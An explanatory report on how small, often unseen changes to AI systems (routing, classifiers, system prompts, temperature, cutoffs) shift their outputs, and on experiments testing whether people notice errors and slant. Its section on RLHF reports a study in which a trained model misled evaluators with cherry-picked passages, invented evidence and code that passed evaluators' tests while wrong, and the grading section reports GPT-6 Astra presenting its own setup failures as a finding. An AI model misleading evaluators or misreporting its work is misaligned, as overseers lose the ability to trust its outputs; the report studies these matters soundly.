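# Can People Tell How an AI Model Is Performing, and Which Small Design Changes Steer Its Decisions?

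## What can be changed in an AI system, and who can see it

An AI system is software that turns an input into an output using patterns learned from data. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. A scoring system turns the record of a person or case into a number that a bank, hospital or welfare office uses to make decisions. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who judge them can't tell how they work. This is because the owner keeps the workings secret, because they are too complex to follow, or both.

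The people who run an AI system can change it at any time, and many of the changes are small. They might add a sentence to the standing instructions, move a default from high to medium, raise a cutoff by five points, or set a different flag (an option) on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. "Small" refers only to the size of the edit, so a one-word edit that reverses a million decisions is still a small change. Measurement is the only way to find out how much effect an edit has. A silent change is an edit to a running system that nobody tells the users about, whether accidental or deliberate.

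### A question put to a language model

The name a user selects in a chat application's menu does not by itself determine which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, a subscriber who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the one labelled Pro. ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to the older GPT-5.6 once they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance.

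Sometimes a program called a router chooses which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical description published with that model, describes a router that considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and phrases such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from live use, including when users switched models, so its choices could change without a new release. In September 2025 the company began testing a switch for sensitive or emotional messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a post in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that such messages might go temporarily to a different model, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

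A safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and replies for dangerous content, can also redirect the question. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. In August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these redirections by about 85 percent in its own testing. Interpreting lab results was one of the uses the company wanted to allow. The less capable model may well have answered the question about the blood test in July, and Fable 5 in late August, under the same product name.

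A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the operator that the software places before the user's words. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use "operator" for those who build on Anthropic's platform. Anthropic is the operator of its own Claude apps and periodically revises their system prompts. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside developers send requests. The same model can therefore behave differently in the app and through the API.

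Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. One addition was an instruction to keep answers brief and give only a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. That instruction alone could shorten the reply about the blood test. Willison also asked the model about a tool for ending conversations that the published text no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to unpublished blocks of instructions, which are added depending on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is not strong evidence, but the published prompt contains no such rules.

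The model itself is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. A developer can replace them without changing the model's name. OpenAI's release notes for February 10, 2026 announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that would make its replies "more measured and grounded in tone", but the name stayed the same. Outsiders can only guess from such a notice whether the company changed the parameters or something around them. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported that an update later that year changed the model in ChatGPT but not in OpenAI's Work and Codex products, so one name covered two versions. Two names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards.

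Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. ChatGPT shows it to paying users as a slider, but an operator using an API can set it without the user seeing it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) gives developers an example in which the replacement model runs with thinking switched off.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit and written z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

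p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), summing over all candidate tokens j

T is the temperature, one of several sampling settings. If the only candidates are "normal", with a score of 2, and "raised", with a score of 1, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent at T = 1, and 88 and 12 percent at T = 0.5. "Raised" comes up less than half as often at the lower temperature, even though the model's parameters are the same. Auditors like to have the log probability (logprob), the logarithm of a candidate's probability, because it shows such a shift immediately. With only the text, they would need many repetitions to detect it.

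AI models compute with rounded numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Different processors split long sums in different ways, and operators often store parameters with fewer digits to save memory and time. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. The tables in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) list what a developer could open to outside evaluators, from sampling settings to the make-up of the training data, but they leave out numerical precision and hardware.

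### A loan application put to a scoring system

A scoring system, such as one a bank uses to assess loan applicants, has fewer layers. Someone first decides what the system should learn to predict. The bank wants to know whether a loan will turn out well, but it can train the system only on something it has recorded, such as whether earlier borrowers missed a payment in their first year. That is a proxy target, a measurable stand-in for what the bank wants to know. Someone also chooses the input data, which means deciding which past borrowers to include, which facts about them to use, and how to handle gaps. Training then sets the weights, which determine how much each fact counts towards the score. Finally, a cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no.

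A change at any of these points can have far-reaching effects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recount that around 2017 one of the objectives behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Even retraining on the same data can produce a model that differs in accuracy and fairness.

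The cutoff is the easiest part to edit, and its effects are easy to work out. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 300 of them score just above the cutoff, and half of those 300 would repay. If the bank raises the cutoff above their scores, it reverses 300 decisions, or 3 percent of the total. Overall accuracy stays the same, because the bank gains 150 correct decisions by rejecting people who would default and loses 150 by rejecting people who would repay.

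The change shifts harm from the bank to applicants. The bank used to lose money on 150 bad loans, and now 150 people who would have repaid are refused loans. Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), an early guide for journalists who investigate algorithms, makes the general point that tuning favours one party or another. If the designers of YouTube's copyright filter tune it to flag fewer legitimate videos, for example, it will often miss more infringing ones. The bank's own records may even show an improvement, because its default rate falls as long as its remaining borrowers default less than half the time. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

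Suppose also that 240 of the 300 belong to a group with 2,000 members among the applicants. That group's approval rate falls by 240/2,000, or 12 percentage points. The rate for the other 8,000 applicants falls by 60/8,000, or 0.75 points. Statistical parity, a common fairness test that Cen and Alur set out, requires that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than some limit. If the rates were equal before, they are now 11.25 points apart. With a limit of 5 points, the system used to pass the test and now fails it, and anyone who tracks only accuracy will miss the change.

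### Whether it is good, whether it changed, and why

In disputes about AI systems, people mix up whether a system is good, whether it has changed, and what caused the change. Each question requires different evidence.

Judging whether a system is good requires a standard and usually a set of correct answers. Developers rely heavily on offline evaluations, which test a system on a fixed set of tasks before or outside live use. A/B tests randomly give live users one of two versions. OpenAI used both methods to see whether GPT-5 was less sycophantic (less prone to flatter users and agree with them) than the earlier GPT-4o. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-5's main model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64 percent lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The two methods roughly agreed here, but they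 can disagree because a fixed set contains only the situations its makers thought of.

An auditor can find out whether a system has changed without knowing what a good answer looks like, by sending the same inputs in March and in June and comparing the results. Some of these inputs may be check queries (papers often call them canaries), for which the auditor already knows the system's true answer. Language models sample their answers, so an unchanged system can answer the same question in two ways, and a single difference is weak evidence of a change. The inputs also have to include cases that the edit affects. In the bank's case, 9,700 of the 10,000 applicants would get the same decision as before.

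Establishing what causes an AI system's behavior requires control over its parts. The usual method is ablation, which means removing or altering one component at a time and measuring the effect. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot separate the effects of, say, an input filter from those of the model behind it. If the answers about blood tests get worse one week, the cause could be the router, the classifier, the system prompt or the parameters.

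### Who sees what

An audit is a structured check of a system's behaviour by someone other than the team that built it, such as a separate department, a hired firm, a regulator or a journalist. What auditors can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's internal parameters, and sometimes its code and training data. Cen and Alur compare the black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and the white-box auditor to someone who can also inspect every component.

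Operators can see and control the harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, memory, tools and settings, but they often rent the model itself from a developer. Similarly, a bank that buys its scores from a vendor knows its own cutoff but may not know the weights behind the scores.

| Who | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own inputs and results; whatever settings and notices the product displays | Other people's results, the full system prompt, the routing rules, the cutoff |
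| Operator | Its own prompts, harness and logs; the usage records that the developer supplies | The parameters, the inside of the developer's classifiers, the hardware |
| Auditor with black-box access | Results for any inputs the auditor chooses | Which component produced a result |
| Auditor with white-box access | The parameters and internal calculations, sometimes code and training data | The live configuration, unless the developer discloses it |
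| Developer | All components it built, and whatever it logs | Effects that it has not measured |

Operators can miss a change of model even when the developer tries to make it visible. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request and the operator has arranged for another model to take over, the reply normally contains a marker where the switch happened. Later turns in the same conversation go straight to the replacement model, but carry no marker. Bricken and colleagues tell developers who build on the model to check the usage record instead, and warn that statistics based on the model they requested will be wrong. Users of the operator's product rely on the operator to tell them about the switch.

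Levels of access are also hard to separate and rank. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and includes access to log probabilities, but researchers define its limits differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's own data) as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count a basic form of it as grey-box access. The more serious complication is that an auditor can have every parameter of a model and still not know which router, classifier and system prompt stand between it and the public. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box access", which covers documentation, code, training data and details of deployment.

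Black-box queries have limits, but they test the system in operation, so Cen and Alur want them as the minimum for any audit, while accepting that some audits need more. Their argument holds only if the auditor tests the same version that the public uses. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before release, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets for most outside evaluations.

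### Secrecy and complexity

More access helps against secrecy much more than against complexity. If a bank refuses to show its credit score formula, applicants cannot check why they were rejected, even if the formula has only five weights and one cutoff. Publishing it would solve that problem. Columbia Journalism Review lists reasons that owners resist publication: competitors could copy the method, the company's reputation could suffer, and people could game the score. The US Freedom of Information Act also lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets in software they have bought from outside.

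A language model with downloadable parameters is the opposite case. Anyone can inspect them, but there may be billions, and reading them does not explain why the model called one blood test normal and another raised. The developer has the same difficulty, and can also miss the consequences of a much simpler edit. Facebook's engineers could see the fivefold weight on reactions in their own code. According to Cen and Alur, the company still did not detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public learned of them only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

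## Experiments on whether people notice errors and slant

Facebook's engineers took about two years to detect the effects of the fivefold weight on reactions, even though they had set it themselves. Users have far less information. They judge how well a system is performing from its output and sometimes an explanation. Researchers test how reliable these judgments are by comparing them with independent evidence, such as how long a task took or an answer known to be correct.

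People notice errors only if they doubt wrong answers more than right ones. An output can influence people without their noticing that it is wrong. For example, a confident tone may raise their trust in right and wrong answers alike.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe it, each developer listed real tasks from a project they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the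 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers wanted to estimate

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

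The developers themselves reported the time for each task in this analysis, so they had the raw numbers. But they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition. Assigning tasks by coin flip solves this on average, because it makes the two sets of tasks alike apart from the AI. In ordinary work, people choose which jobs to use AI for instead of assigning them at random.

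Expertise didn't help much. Most of the developers had over a decade of experience, and they were working on code they knew well. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a detailed description of the study did worse, predicting time savings of 39 and 38 percent. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and that six did not. The rest were unclear.

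The slowdown result is dated. The models are old, only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before, and the projects were large and had strict quality standards. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who returned from the first study were 18 percent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include no effect.

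METR does not trust these numbers either, and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

Even one such task can distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 4 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI shortens to two hours. AI reduces the total from 36 hours to about 17, a saving of 52 percent. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is 4 percent.

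METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably worsened the selection bias. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long tasks had taken. The follow-up therefore weakens the claim that AI slows experts down today, but it doesn't show that developers have become better at judging their own speed. METR still treats developers' reports of very high speedups as unreliable.

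### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could judge whether a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

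The researchers scored two abilities. The first is calibration, which means that among answers given 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should be right. To measure it, they sorted the estimates into bins and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n(m)/N) × |average confidence in bin m − share correct in bin m|, summing over all bins m

Here n(m) is the number of estimates in bin m and N is the total number of estimates. The second ability is discrimination, measured as how often a person gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

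A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 answered 55 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, so someone who gave every answer a 55 percent chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero but would be no help in finding the mistakes.

On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. On both kinds of question, they were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 0.59 on this discrimination for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for PaLM 2 and 0.59 for GPT-4o. The models' own probabilities, which participants could not see, scored 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The log probabilities contained information that would have helped participants, but the explanations did not convey it.

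Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They agreed with it 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

The test was hard. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong far more often than they would be on everyday questions. The researchers also told participants in the trivia part not to look anything up. The scores apply to laypeople who have only the model's text to go on, as many patients do when they ask about a blood test.

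### Confident wording and one-sided arguments

Slant is a bias in how a system presents a matter, and it can come from tone, omission or the choice of quotations, without any false statement. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues kept the models' answers the same and changed how the explanations sounded. The prompt instructed the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Another instruction, to use as few words as possible, cut GPT-3.5's median explanation from 115 words to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

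People were most confident with the wording "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". They were also more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with none. But the extra text did not make them better at finding errors. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistics favour no real difference between the two.

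An operator could put either instruction into a system prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt that Willison examined asks for brief answers. If the effect of length carries over to current models, that instruction alone would have made users a little less confident in the answers, whether or not they were less accurate.

Wording can also help users when it accurately reflects the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system whose tone follows the model's own probability by keeping only the responses where the two matched. Calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own answers to the questions did not, presumably because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a layperson which of the others is right.

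*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whole arguments, where slant can be subtler than in tone. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The training target is human approval, which stands in for correctness much as a missed payment stands in for a bad loan.

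The researchers compared a model before and after such training. In one task, 35 evaluators saw a passage, a question about it, two possible answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators which version of the model they were judging.

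For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ratings of arguments about such passages and the other on the public's general preferences between chatbots. In all three set-ups, evaluators approved the trained model's output more often, although it was hardly more correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| What the model was trained on | Rise in approval | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
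|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than guessing between two answers, which would be wrong about half the time. These people's job was to find errors, and on the passages they earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, 558 seconds against 540, and still did worse.

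Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other halfway through, which evaluators spotted easily. After training, it argued consistently, picked out passages that favoured the wrong answer, and invented more plausible evidence. For programming tasks, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests. Some of the resulting programs were wrong but passed every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on those tests.

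Researchers dispute whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages off after about 480 tokens, although the model could take 4,096. They estimate that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

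Chandna and colleagues then reran the version based on general preferences with a newer model, full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They still did not see the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, so the cuts cannot fully explain it. The original study's first author told them that limited information was part of the design, because the human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

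Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and their objection mostly does not affect its finding that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from the second version of the model than from the first. The objection does undermine the claim that standard training produces such a model, and therefore any use of the 24-point rise as an estimate for commercial products. The dispute is also an example of an unnoticed setting, because a length limit in a configuration file had a large effect on what the model learned and the paper never mentioned it. The released starting version of the model answered "B" in 88.5 percent of cases, which its developers had not known.

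Both experiments could measure slant because every question had a right answer. A chatbot's lean towards a political party can't be checked against right answers, so an experimenter has to record people's opinions before and after the conversation, compare them with those of people who used a neutral version, and ask participants separately whether they noticed a lean. A shift in opinion alone wouldn't show that people had missed the lean, since they can recognise a slant and still find the argument good.

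### Whether seeing the workings helps

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people how a model works helps them judge it, in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

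In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Two groups saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two saw one that used eight. In each pair, one group could see the model's weights and the other saw only the predicted price. The fifth group had no model. The predictions were the same for all four groups with a model, so any difference in behaviour between those groups had to come from the presentation.

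Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Someone who can see that the model adds a fixed sum for every bathroom has enough information to work out why.

People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output. They did not follow it more closely when it was right, though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who saw only its prediction. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

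This is probably because the weights took up people's attention. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier rounds. In the fourth, some participants also saw a short note that the apartment had an unusual layout, and seeing the weights put them at almost no disadvantage.

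This fits the result on confident wording. A warning about the specific case helped people, as an honest "I am not sure" did, but general information about the model did not. Such a warning requires someone to know in advance which cases are odd, and the researchers knew because they had chosen the apartments. An operator can also flag unusual inputs, but can't warn about an error nobody has thought of.

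The participants were also laypeople who earned $2.50 for a short online task. A professional valuer who used the same five weights every day might find them more useful, so the experiments are weak evidence against giving auditors white-box access. They are better evidence against assuming that a loan applicant who receives the bank's formula will notice its errors.

### Grading by hand

Evaluators with three minutes miss a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, used a slower method and graded models on the kind of work its own staff do. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October 2026 round gave six models eleven realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric that listed what Epoch would expect from an employee who did the task. A model's score is the share of rubric items that its work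 satisfies.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee. The points a model loses may also be the ones that matter most. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial of other models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A quick reader would see an interesting result, and only someone who checked the settings would find the mistake. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, by contrast, was a fault anyone could see at a glance.

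Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the successors of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark scores. The index ranks models against one another, so first place doesn't mean a model's work is good enough to use. Its ranking can also differ from the graders' results. In October the index put GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1, but the two had the same average when graded by hand.

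Careful grading is expensive, so the task sets are small and the averages are imprecise. With eleven equally weighted tasks, one task can move the average by up to nine points, so two models that tie at 65 percent may not be equally good. Epoch also set the grading standard itself, and another employer might weigh the same faults differently. Epoch has removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try. This keeps the test useful but makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

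### Paid sessions and months of use

A paid participant who judges 40 answers or 12 apartments is a poor substitute for someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year. Regular users can look things up, and they sometimes find out later that an answer was wrong. They also know what the system's replies normally look like, so they may notice a sudden change in length or tone that would mean nothing to a new user. But familiarity can also make them miss errors if they stop checking a tool that has usually been right. Short experiments can't show which effect is stronger. METR's trials, which followed people through their ordinary work, come closest to daily use, but they measured time, not whether anyone noticed a change in the tool.

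None of the experiments described here switched a model halfway through and asked people whether anything was different. Wen and colleagues had people judge two versions blind, but one output at a time. A proper test would secretly change the model for a random half of a group of regular users, then ask all of them whether anything was different. The unchanged half matters because people also report changes that never happened. If 40 percent of the changed group and 30 percent of the unchanged group say the model is different, the change accounts for only ten of the 40 percentage points. A company that reads its users' complaints normally has no such comparison group, and neither do users who pool their experiences to audit a service.

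Such a test would need regular users who agree to take part, and METR's follow-up shows that the keenest ones opt out when they might have to work without their AI tools. One developer who did enrol completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

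## Experiments that change one setting at a time

Researchers can easily experiment on an AI system, whereas secretly switching the model for its regular users is hard. They have run ablations on prompts, processors, memory limits and training data. Many of the differences they report are only a few points, so it helps to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

### How many questions it takes

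Suppose a model correctly answers 70 percent of all questions of some kind, and an edit to its system prompt lowers this to 67 percent. An evaluator can test only a sample of these questions. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (the power).

If each version gets its own random questions, the number of questions per version is

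n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two true success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 questions per version. The difference is squared, so a fall of 1.5 points would take nearly 15,000.

Much of this cost comes from the luck of the draw, because one version may get more of the hard questions. Giving both versions the same questions removes that luck. The only informative questions are then those that exactly one version gets right. If d is the share of such questions and δ the difference in accuracy, the evaluator needs

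n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

With d at 10 percent and δ at 3 points, n is about 870. The old version alone would answer about 57 of those questions correctly, and the new version alone about 30. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, calculates how often 87 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about once in 200 attempts.

Pairing saves fewer questions as the two versions disagree more often. At 30 percent disagreement, the evaluator needs about 2,600 questions. If the two versions' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on 43 percent of questions and pairing would save nothing. Random sampling of tokens also adds disagreement. Running the old version twice shows how much of the disagreement is unrelated to the edit.

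Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, an expert role with a prescribed method, and an instruction to reply with one letter. On the newest test (77 questions), a small model scored 53, 60 and 70 percent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). On 1,037 older questions, the same model scored 63, 62 and 63 percent. The first result looks like a false positive. With eight models tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about a third if the tests are independent.

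A small test can miss a real difference, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that there is none. Ku therefore also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of more than a set margin, here 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed all nine comparisons between prompts. The two smallest models passed none, although their differences on the larger set weren't significant either.

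### Wording and layout

The largest effects of prompt changes come from older models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as capitals, colons, line breaks, and "(A)" instead of "[A]". They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The gap can only grow as researchers try more layouts, so it shows how much an unlucky choice can matter. A typical edit changes accuracy by less.

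The choice of layout could also change which model looked better. In 14 percent of cases where LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least 2 points under one layout, another layout reversed the order by at least as much. In 76 percent of these reversals, both opposite results were significant by McNemar's test. The test worked properly, since each model was better under one of the layouts, but a paired test on a single prompt can't show that the result depends on the prompt.

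Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blamed much of this sensitivity on the scoring. One common shortcut compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most likely letter as its answer. But a model about to write "The correct option is B" may give all four letters tiny probabilities, in which case their order is a poor guide to its answer. Other scoring programs look for an exact phrase and mark a correct paraphrase as wrong.

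Hua and colleagues ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and had another language model compare each written answer with the correct one. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the old scoring ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the other model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The four open models also kept nearly the same ranking from template to template, which they had not done under the old scoring.

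A model's average score can stay steady across prompt templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73 percent of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 52 percent. Someone comparing models can ignore changes that cancel out, but they matter to someone who asks a single question about a blood test, because the answer may depend on how the question is worded.

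Tests from 2026 support part of each view. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) compared pairs of open models under five prompt wordings and measured how much the gap between the two models changed. On questions about graphs (networks of points and lines), the median change was 25 points when they took the most likely letter at the start of the reply. It fell to 5 points when they added a line beginning "ANSWER:" and read the letter there. Most of the apparent sensitivity on graphs therefore came from the scoring method, as Hua and colleagues had argued. For questions about molecules and music, the same correction made almost no difference.

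Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then gave the models tools, small programs that compute the right answer, and the results became sensitive to the prompt's wording again. On molecules, the gap between two models typically moved 17 points across wordings when the models had to decide whether to call a tool, but only 2 points when the prompt already contained the tool's result. Qwen3-8B, asked to count the heavy atoms in a molecule, called the tool under four wordings and was right each time. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, ran out of space and got the answer wrong. Better scoring can't fix this, because the wording changed what the model did. The effect also depended on the software. With the models' own tool-calling format, the researchers detected no such increase in sensitivity on molecules.

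Commercial models can be steady under one change in wording and fragile under another. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, split words, stray quotation marks and other noise to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The worst word-level change lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. Among six open models, a single kind of change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases.

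Ku found that GPT-5's score stayed within 2 points, while Romanou and colleagues found that it fell by nine. Ku let the model think at length and changed only the instructions. Romanou and colleagues kept thinking to a minimum, damaged the questions themselves and reported the worst result from several kinds of damage. Ku's questions were also easy for GPT-5, which got almost 99 percent right under every prompt, so few of its answers were uncertain enough to change. The difference in thinking probably explains only part of the gap, because when Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from the damage shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

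When Ku switched off thinking in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores fell by up to 8 points, mostly in logical reasoning, whereas rewriting the whole prompt had barely lowered them. An operator who refines the wording but leaves reasoning effort on a low default may be working on the wrong setting.

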